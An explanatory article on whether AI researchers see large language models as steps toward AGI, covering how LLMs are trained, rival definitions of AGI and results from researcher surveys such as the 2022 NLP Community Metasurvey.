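# What AI researchers believe about large language models as steps toward artificial general intelligence, and what follows from those beliefs

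## What are researchers asked about language models and AGI?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition.

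Since 2022, several groups have asked AI researchers how LLMs bear on AGI. Most respondents to a 2022 survey of language researchers called recent large models a significant step toward AGI, while most respondents to a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would get there. The two sets of respondents were answering different questions, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

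### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one on text, a program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds the network a stretch of them. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Given "water boils at a hundred", a half-trained network might give "degrees" a probability of 0.5. The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. Binz and colleagues (2025), in a paper on what LLMs mean for scientific practice, describe models with billions of parameters trained on trillions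 of tokens. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* notes that nearly all current large models use some form of a network design called the transformer.

A network that is good at predicting the next token in a chemistry textbook must encode some chemistry in its parameters. More generally, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) points out that next-token prediction requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Researchers disagree about how far that knowledge goes.

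After this stage, a network only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if adding to a page of exam problems. So developers train it further. People rate or compare its answers, and reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more probable, adjusts the parameters to favor the answers people preferred. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel on the future of AI research. The panel's report (AAAI, 2025) puts the number of people giving feedback in the thousands and calls the cost a major bottleneck. More recently, developers have also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, and training reinforces the chains that end in a correct result. People call models trained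 this way "reasoning models".

Developers then connect the model to other software. For example, a search program can fetch documents for the model to summarise. AAAI also lists calculators, citation databases and formal planning programs. An "agent" is an LLM that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command.

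Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, without changing the basic method. In its best-known defence, the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that can make use of more computation are the most effective in the end. Scaling is hard to ask about in a survey because the basic method keeps changing. In early 2022 it was, more or less, predicting text with a large transformer. Whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning counts as scaling that method or as changing it is a matter of judgement, so a researcher who doubted scaling in 2022 and one who doubts it in 2026 may be doubting different things.

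### Four questions that sound alike

The *step claim* is that recent large models are significant progress toward AGI. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked about it in a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language. Respondents marked on a four-point scale how far they agreed that recent developments in large-scale machine learning, such as language modelling and reinforcement learning, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI". Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the sense they thought the community ought to use. They also didn't specify what makes something a step, so respondents could agree because they thought an LLM might become a component of a later AGI, because LLMs show how much a system can learn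 from data, or just because LLMs might speed up other research.

The *sufficiency claim* is much stronger. It holds that current methods, scaled up, would be enough to reach AGI, so a single missing ingredient would make it false. In its 2025 survey, AAAI asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. That wording covers more than language models, but The Decoder's headline mentioned only them: *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Three years earlier, Michael and colleagues had asked a similar question, whether scaled-up versions of established techniques would suffice to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. That question was not about AGI, so the answers apply to AGI only by inference. The inference is weak in at least one direction,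 since a system might solve every practical language problem and still be very bad at much else.

The *arrival claim* is that existing systems already are AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made it in a 2023 essay. According to Musser, their reason was that LLMs at the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The claim resurfaced in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and whether future systems based on a similar technology would be. The answers are useful but don't tell us whether researchers think these systems are AGI, since someone can call an animal intelligent without thinking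 that it has human-level ability in every area.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point at which machines could fully take over every occupation. Half of the respondents are given probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and estimate the year for each, while the other half are given years and estimate the probabilities.

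A researcher's estimate of when HLMI will arrive doesn't show how they expect it to be built. Someone who expects it by 2045 may be picturing an LLM that uses far more chips, or something not yet invented.

If an LLM-based system already is AGI, then current methods were enough. If scaling current methods would be enough, then today's models are progress toward AGI. Neither inference works in reverse, so a person can believe that today's models are progress without believing that scaling would be enough, or believe that scaling would be enough without believing that AGI already exists.

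A hypothetical researcher has worked on machine translation for fifteen years. She used to build systems for translating while colleagues built others for summarising and answering questions. Now a single LLM does all of it, so she readily agrees with the step claim. But she also thinks that a human-level system must keep learning while it works, as a new employee does, and an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training. She thinks more text and chips would not fix this because the fault is in the method. She therefore marks the sufficiency claim "unlikely" and rejects the arrival claim. When asked for a date, she writes 2045 because she expects someone to have solved the learning problem by then.

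These answers are consistent. The petrol engine was a significant step toward the aeroplane, even though more horsepower alone would never have made a car fly. Her answers would conflict only if she believed that AGI must be built with nothing carried over from LLMs, because then she should also have rejected the claim that LLMs are a step toward it.

Real respondents combine answers in a similar way. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, the same people saw both the step claim and the statement about scaling in NLP. A narrow majority accepted the step claim and a large majority rejected the scaling statement, so many respondents must have done both.

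### How the question arose

Earlier surveys mainly asked when AGI would arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, reviews previous attempts. The oldest, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence in the early 1970s. Michie also asked about industrial spin-offs and about what brain research and machine intelligence might contribute to each other. In 2009 another group handed out paper forms at an AGI conference and got 21 back. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 anonymous answers at a conference, a response rate of 41 percent, and found people a little more guarded than the 2009 group. These samples are tiny and drawn from people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI or a related subject.

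AI Impacts began its much larger series of surveys in 2016 and has kept the questions about dates nearly the same since, so the rounds can be compared. Because these questions have changed so little, the surveys hardly mention LLMs as candidates for human-level AI. However, the 2023 list of 39 tasks that an AI might one day manage does include fine-tuning an open-source LLM without help.

A panel on long-term AI futures that AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009 also provides evidence of researchers' opinions before LLMs. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman. According to AAAI's page on the panel, its remit included the prospect of systems with "human-level" abilities and the fear of losing control of them. Most of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term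 AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They added that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. One group on the panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

The panel was a discussion among about two dozen prominent researchers, without a vote count, so it shows their general mood more than how opinion was divided. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers and attributed it mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that Stanford project back to the panel. Seven of the panel's members,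 including Horvitz and Selman, also sat on the AAAI panel that reported in 2025.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shifted the question from when AGI would arrive to whether language models were a step toward it. It wrote fluent prose and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input. Michael and colleagues explain that GPT-3 and PaLM, a large Google model released in 2022, had renewed discussion of AGI, including whether the field was advancing toward it. In May and June of 2022, they asked researchers about the claim that such models were a step toward AGI. ChatGPT came out that November. In March 2023, a Microsoft group that had tested an early version of GPT-4 published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", and the argument over whether language models were leading to AGI, or had already reached it, spread well beyond the research community.

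### The main surveys since 2022

Surveys still mostly collect dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats expert surveys as a way to gather probabilities or dates for AGI milestones. It also covers the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, who answer questions about more specific events, such as whether AI will have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

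AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, who could choose which themes to answer, so at most 475 people answered any single question. About 55 percent took the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. The most recent entry in the table is a small online poll by the publication Cybernews, which the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported.

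Only one survey in the table asked whether LLMs are a step toward AGI, and it did so before ChatGPT was released. None of the surveys asked the same people both that question and whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI.

| When | Survey | Who was asked | Answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | Michael and colleagues | Authors of at least two recent NLP papers | 327 | Step claim; scaling, for NLP problems only |
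| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | Dates |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | Authors in six AI venues | 2,778 | Dates |
| November 2024–January 2025 | Højer and colleagues | Researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields | 303 | Whether current and future LLM-based systems are "intelligent" |
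| December 2024 | AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Authors in six AI venues | 1,580 | Dates |
| Published March 2025 | AAAI | The AAAI community | Up to 475 | Sufficiency claim |
| October 2026 | Cybernews, in Playtech | Authors of AI papers, including preprints | 103 | Arrival claim; sufficiency claim; dates |

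## What do researchers mean by AGI?

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trace this history in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), as part of a review of nine definitions. They point out that Legg and Goertzel's wording doesn't specify which tasks a machine must do or which people it must match.

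Later definitions differ mostly on those two points. A few are based on how well a system learns rather than on a list of tasks.

### Learning in unfamiliar situations

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and boiled them down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then put the idea into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

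Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
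- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
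- Υ (upsilon) is the total.

An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would collect a lot of reward in the chess environment. But that environment is fairly complex, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in nearly all the others. It scores below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, picks the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

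Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. The measure also doesn't specify a score for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter didn't know what a person would score, and speculated that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input. Researchers can therefore use the formula to rank some agents, but not to determine when AGI has arrived.

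In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He argues that intelligence can be "general" only relative to some range of tasks, and that the range worth using is the human one. He thinks the human mind is general in the same limited way as the human body, which evolved for running on the savanna and is also good for climbing, swimming and skydiving, but is useless on the surface of Venus. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms.

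He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over such a range. For each task, the quantity he averages is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while practising. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice would have to be rewritten to handle the test as well. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and adds a weight for how much people value the task.

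Two systems that become equally good at a new board game can get different scores. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1 for both, a system that needed 0.2 of experience gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and one that needed 0.5 gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The faster learner therefore counts as twice as intelligent on that game. A system whose designers built in the winning strategy would get close to zero, because it had nothing to adapt to.

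In Chollet's scheme, an algorithm that trains a neural network can be an intelligent system, but the finished network, running with fixed parameters, is only a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. It's debatable how well this fits an LLM, because its parameters stay fixed during use but it can pick up a new task from examples in its input, which looks like learning. Chollet did allow skill programs a working memory and some ability to adapt within a task, so he could reply that an LLM is doing no more than that.

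The paper also introduced ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles meant to test this kind of efficiency, which people can solve without practice. Chollet later proposed a test for AGI itself, which is met when it is no longer possible to create benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades families of AGI definitions against shared criteria, credits Chollet's approach with being hard to satisfy by adding training data, but objects that a benchmark built from one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

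### Work and money

Probably the best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and that economic value gives people something to measure. But they note that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. A system could also be capable of a job but never earn anything from it, because of the law or because people don't want a machine doing it.

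OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Read literally, "most economically valuable work" might well require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI intended this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted a much cruder test in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites December 2024 reporting that, under an agreement between the two companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This threshold suits a contract because accountants can check it, but it's an odd definition of intelligence, since a competitor's price cut could postpone AGI without any change in the technology. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, under which a panel of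 independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

### Comparison with people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does compared with people. The other is generality, or whether it performs at that level on one clearly defined set of tasks or on a wide range of them. A chess program, for example, can be superhuman but narrow. The levels for general systems are as follows.

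| Level | Minimum performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman AGI | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English essays against those of fluent, literate people. The system doesn't need consciousness or a robot body. It also doesn't need to be in use anywhere, because they assess what it could do. However, they treat the ability to learn new tasks, and to know when to ask for help, as a prerequisite for generality.

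In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". The models wrote short essays and simple code at a competent level but did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4. Readers could easily take the label "Emerging AGI" for a much bigger claim than it is.

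The grid by Morris and colleagues has levels of performance but only two kinds of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise it for this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. A bigger practical problem with the grid is that there was no agreed set of tasks for testing systems, so Morris and colleagues could only place systems on it approximately.

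In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10 percent, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 percent means AGI.

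| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
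| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", and two people who use the same model for different things could therefore disagree about how close it is to a human. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly predict automation.

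Adding up the ten ability scores lets a system make up for a complete lack of one ability with strength in the others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that this misreads the psychology, because a person with an extreme deficit in one area usually struggles to function overall. It therefore compares several ways of averaging. The choice matters a lot for a model like GPT-5, because a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. The choice affects how far away AGI seems but not what counts as AGI, since a system with full marks on everything gets 100 percent by any method.

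Requiring full marks on everything may be too strict, though. A deaf mathematician would lose marks for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Older intelligence tests for humans had a similar flaw. According to Legg and Hutter, David Wechsler added non-verbal problems to his tests because the older ones put deaf people, among others, at a disadvantage.

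### What surveys tell their respondents

Survey designers must either give a definition of AGI that many respondents don't share or give none. Michael and colleagues deliberately gave none in 2022, so their survey measures whether researchers agree with a sentence as they would naturally use it. Two people can therefore both tick "agree" while thinking of quite different machines.

The answer format helped somewhat with the lack of a definition. The scale had no neutral midpoint, so people with even a slight leaning had to choose a side, but anyone who thought the term "AGI" was meaningless could answer that the question was ill-posed. Respondents could also predict what share of their colleagues would agree. To do this, they had to guess what their colleagues took AGI to mean as well as what they believed about it.

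In the surveys that Grace and colleagues report, AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of AGI. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL applies the same standard to every occupation. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

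HLMI is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so HLMI would require very good robots. The machine also has to be cheaper than human workers, so a system that matched the best human at everything for ten times the wage wouldn't qualify. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL seem nearly equivalent, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, but respondents give far later dates for FAOL.

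The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Cybernews, in its small poll of October 2026, used the level of a well-educated human as its standard, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Højer and colleagues asked researchers about intelligence instead of AGI and had them choose the criteria for it.

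### One system, many verdicts

Suppose an AI system is better at mathematics than expert mathematicians. On most short desk tasks, such as summarising a contract or fixing a program, it does about as well as a typical skilled worker. On projects that last several weeks, it loses track of the work, so a person has to supervise it. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it carries nothing over from one job to the next.

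| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No verdict | The formula gives a score that nobody can compute, and sets no threshold |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No | The finished network has skill, but the definition concerns how efficiently a system gains new skills |
| OpenAI's charter | No | A system that needs supervision on long projects isn't "highly autonomous" |
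| Profit threshold of 2023 | Depends on sales | Only the profits it could generate matter |
| Levels of AGI | Level 1, arguably Level 2 | It reaches the median on many tasks but is weak at learning new ones |
| Ten-ability score | No | It can get at most 90 percent with nothing for long-term memory storage |
| Generality alone | Yes | It handles a wide range of topics and tasks |
| HLMI and FAOL | No | It can't do every task or occupation, and it needs help |
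| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Many desk jobs consist largely of long projects |
| Level of a well-educated human | Probably not | Well-educated people remember last week's work |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that LLMs were already AGI, using "generality alone" as their criterion. Morris and colleagues reply that a system also has to do its many tasks reliably.

The system's best ability hardly affects any of the verdicts. It gets 10 points out of 100 from Hendrycks and colleagues for beating expert mathematicians, the same mathematics score as GPT-5, because they require only what a well-educated adult can do. Legg and Hutter's formula would give its mathematics about as little weight as Deep Blue's chess.

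If engineers found a way for the system to keep learning, it could reach 100 percent on the ten-ability score if it did well on everything else, but it would still fall short of OpenAI's charter for as long as someone had to supervise it. If the system no longer needed supervision but its parameters stayed frozen, it might satisfy the charter and still score no higher than 90 percent. Two researchers could agree on every fact about either system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. When a survey leaves the term undefined, its results mix disagreements about the definition with disagreements about the technology.

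### Should researchers drop the term?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the research community should stop treating AGI as its overarching goal, and they decline to define the term themselves. Part of their case is that a shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to build. They don't object to disagreement itself. Researchers also dispute what privacy and fairness mean, but those disputes are widely recognized, whereas a company announcing progress toward AGI makes it sound as if everyone agrees on what AGI is.

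They also think the vagueness leads to bad science. If a paper claims a step toward AGI without saying what would have counted against that claim, no result could refute it. Researchers can then easily run an open-ended experiment, find something interesting, and present it afterwards as confirmation of a hypothesis. The word "general" is also vague. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including performing many tasks specified in advance, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A system could easily have one of these properties and lack another.

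Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that calling an ability part of intelligence is partly a judgement that it's worth having, much as calling a condition healthy is. OpenAI's charter puts economic value first, and someone who cares more about art or about looking after people could reasonably choose differently. They say that defining AGI as if such choices were purely technical excludes the public and other disciplines from a decision that affects them. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

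The usual response to disputes over the term AGI is that it only needs a better definition. Morris and colleagues agree that the term is contested, and they designed their levels so that rival definitions can coexist as different points on one path. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also moved away from a single threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that without measurement researchers can't communicate progress and policymakers can't write good rules. Chollet makes a more modest case for his own definition, claiming that researchers can act on it but not that it is the one true definition.

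Legg and Hutter caution against defining a concept by its tests. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the concept as well as possible and accept that any test of it will be imperfect. Similarly, if AGI is defined as scoring 100 percent on a fixed list of tasks, developers can train for the list. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by specifying abilities and kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions.

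Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids their objections. They still think that a single goal for the whole field conflicts with having many goals, and that the term "AGI" has too much cultural weight for careful definitions to overcome.

The reply seems right about measurement. Others can check and dispute the claim that GPT-5 scores 57 percent on these ten abilities, whatever they think of the label. But the reply doesn't address the point about values, because somebody still had to decide that hearing and music should count for as much as mathematics. It also can't show that AGI is a good goal, since people can precisely measure things that aren't worth pursuing.

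The measurement part of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' critique matters most for interpreting surveys. The critique applies most strongly to questions that use the word AGI without defining it, as the 2022 survey did. It applies much less to the AI Impacts questions about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. A researcher can accept the whole critique and still estimate that date, because the question doesn't depend on what intelligence is.

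## Do researchers see recent models as steps toward AGI?

In 2022, a narrow majority of language researchers saw recent models as steps toward AGI. The evidence is a single question in the NLP Community Metasurvey, by Michael and colleagues. The survey took place about five months before ChatGPT made language models famous, so it may be a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### How the metasurvey worked

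Michael and colleagues wanted the views of active NLP researchers, defined as people who had published at least two papers in the main computational linguistics conferences and journals in the previous three years. Anyone doing NLP research could take part, and 480 people did, but the published results cover only the 327 who met this definition, about 5 percent of all the researchers who met it. The organisers promised to donate $10 per participant to a charity of the participant's choice.

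They looked for questions that NLP researchers were already arguing about in public, especially ones where people seemed to see themselves as part of an embattled minority or an obvious majority. They voted on a long list, kept about 30, and tested them on about 26 people, who pointed out wording that seemed leading or confusing.

Most of the questions were statements to agree or disagree with. The statement about AGI progress was that recent developments in large-scale machine learning "are significant steps toward the development of AGI". Respondents could answer "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree", and the "weakly" answers were meant for even the slightest leaning. They could instead say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough to answer, or that they preferred not to say.

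Of those who took a side, 57 percent agreed or weakly agreed. Fewer than 20 percent opted out of any question, so between about 46 and 57 percent of all 327 respondents accepted the step claim. Some of them were probably nearly undecided. Even a random sample of 300 people would have a margin of error of nearly plus or minus six points, and this sample wasn't random. The result shows that opinion was divided, but it's weak evidence that most of the field accepted the step claim.

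It's also unclear how literally to take the answers. Michael and colleagues suggest interpreting them as something between sincere belief and signalling. Respondents might disagree with a statement because they associate it with a camp they dislike, or agree because they think the prevailing view should move in that direction. People answering quickly may also substitute an easier question. They could easily answer whether these models are impressive instead of whether they are significant steps toward AGI.

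### Steps toward AGI and the limits of scaling

Far fewer of the same respondents, 17 percent, agreed that scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP.

If 100 people had answered both questions in these proportions, 57 would have accepted the step claim and 83 would have rejected the scaling statement, so at least 40 would have done both. That means at least 70 percent of the people who saw recent models as significant steps toward AGI thought that scaling wouldn't even solve all the important problems in their own field. The true minimum could be lower, because people could opt out of either question, but this combination of views was clearly common.

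The scaling statement is extreme, though. Even a researcher who expected scaling to solve all but one important language problem would have had to disagree with it. The 83 percent therefore include people who were quite optimistic about scaling, as well as people who thought it was a waste of effort.

Respondents also disagreed about what would be needed besides scaling. Half thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of how the words in a sentence relate. About half thought some important problems would require strong assumptions that experts build into a system, such as a universal grammar. At least 33 people in the imaginary group of 100 would have rejected the scaling statement without agreeing that linguistic structure was necessary.

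Michael and colleagues also asked which area would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years. The most popular answer, chosen by 33 percent of respondents, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Each part of the survey ended with meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict what percentage of the target group would agree or weakly agree with each statement. Respondents chose from five ranges: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 percent. Michael and colleagues calculated the average prediction by counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. For example, if 60 people chose 40–60 percent and 40 people chose 20–40 percent, the average prediction would be (60 × 50 + 40 × 30) ÷ 100 = 42 percent.

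| Statement, shortened | Agreed (%) | Predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57 | 57 |
| Scaling will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| Some important problems will require linguistic structure | 50 | 38 |
| Some important problems will require expert-designed assumptions | 51 | 37 |
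| Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 61 | 42 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51 | 49 |
| A model trained on images and other data too could understand language | 67 | 60 |

Respondents' 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. They thought the field was almost evenly divided, but opponents of the statement outnumbered supporters by nearly five to one.

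Michael and colleagues call mistaken beliefs of this kind, about what a community believes, "false sociological beliefs". They took the idea from the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers polled their fellow philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that a field's received wisdom depends less on what most people in it think than on what most of them believe the majority thinks.

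Such mistakes can affect what research gets done. A doctoral student might drop her plan to study linguistic structure because she expects reviewers to consider the topic obsolete. Another researcher might spend three pages defending a claim that nearly every reader already accepts.

Some of the errors could come from respondents who had no idea what their colleagues think and picked the middle range, which counts as 50 percent. That guess is nearly right for the step claim and badly wrong for the scaling statement, even though the respondent knows equally little about both. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The perfect match on the step claim is also partly a coincidence, because of how they averaged the predictions. If every respondent had known that the true figure was 57 percent, they would all have picked 40–60 percent and the average would have been 50.

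But guessing the middle can't explain the whole pattern. Respondents who did that would have predicted around 50 percent for linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions, which would have been almost exactly right, but the actual predictions were 38 and 37 percent. Respondents also predicted a minority for the influence of linguistics and cognitive science, when there was a clear majority. In all these cases, they overestimated the field's enthusiasm for scale.

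One possible cause is that people building very large models were the most vocal at the time. Another is that respondents, mostly academics, imagined more industry researchers among the people they were making predictions about.

More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. The 5 percent who were "completely confident" were wrong by an average of 20.9 percentage points. The "slightly confident" were the most accurate, with an average error of 18.5 points, though the difference is small.

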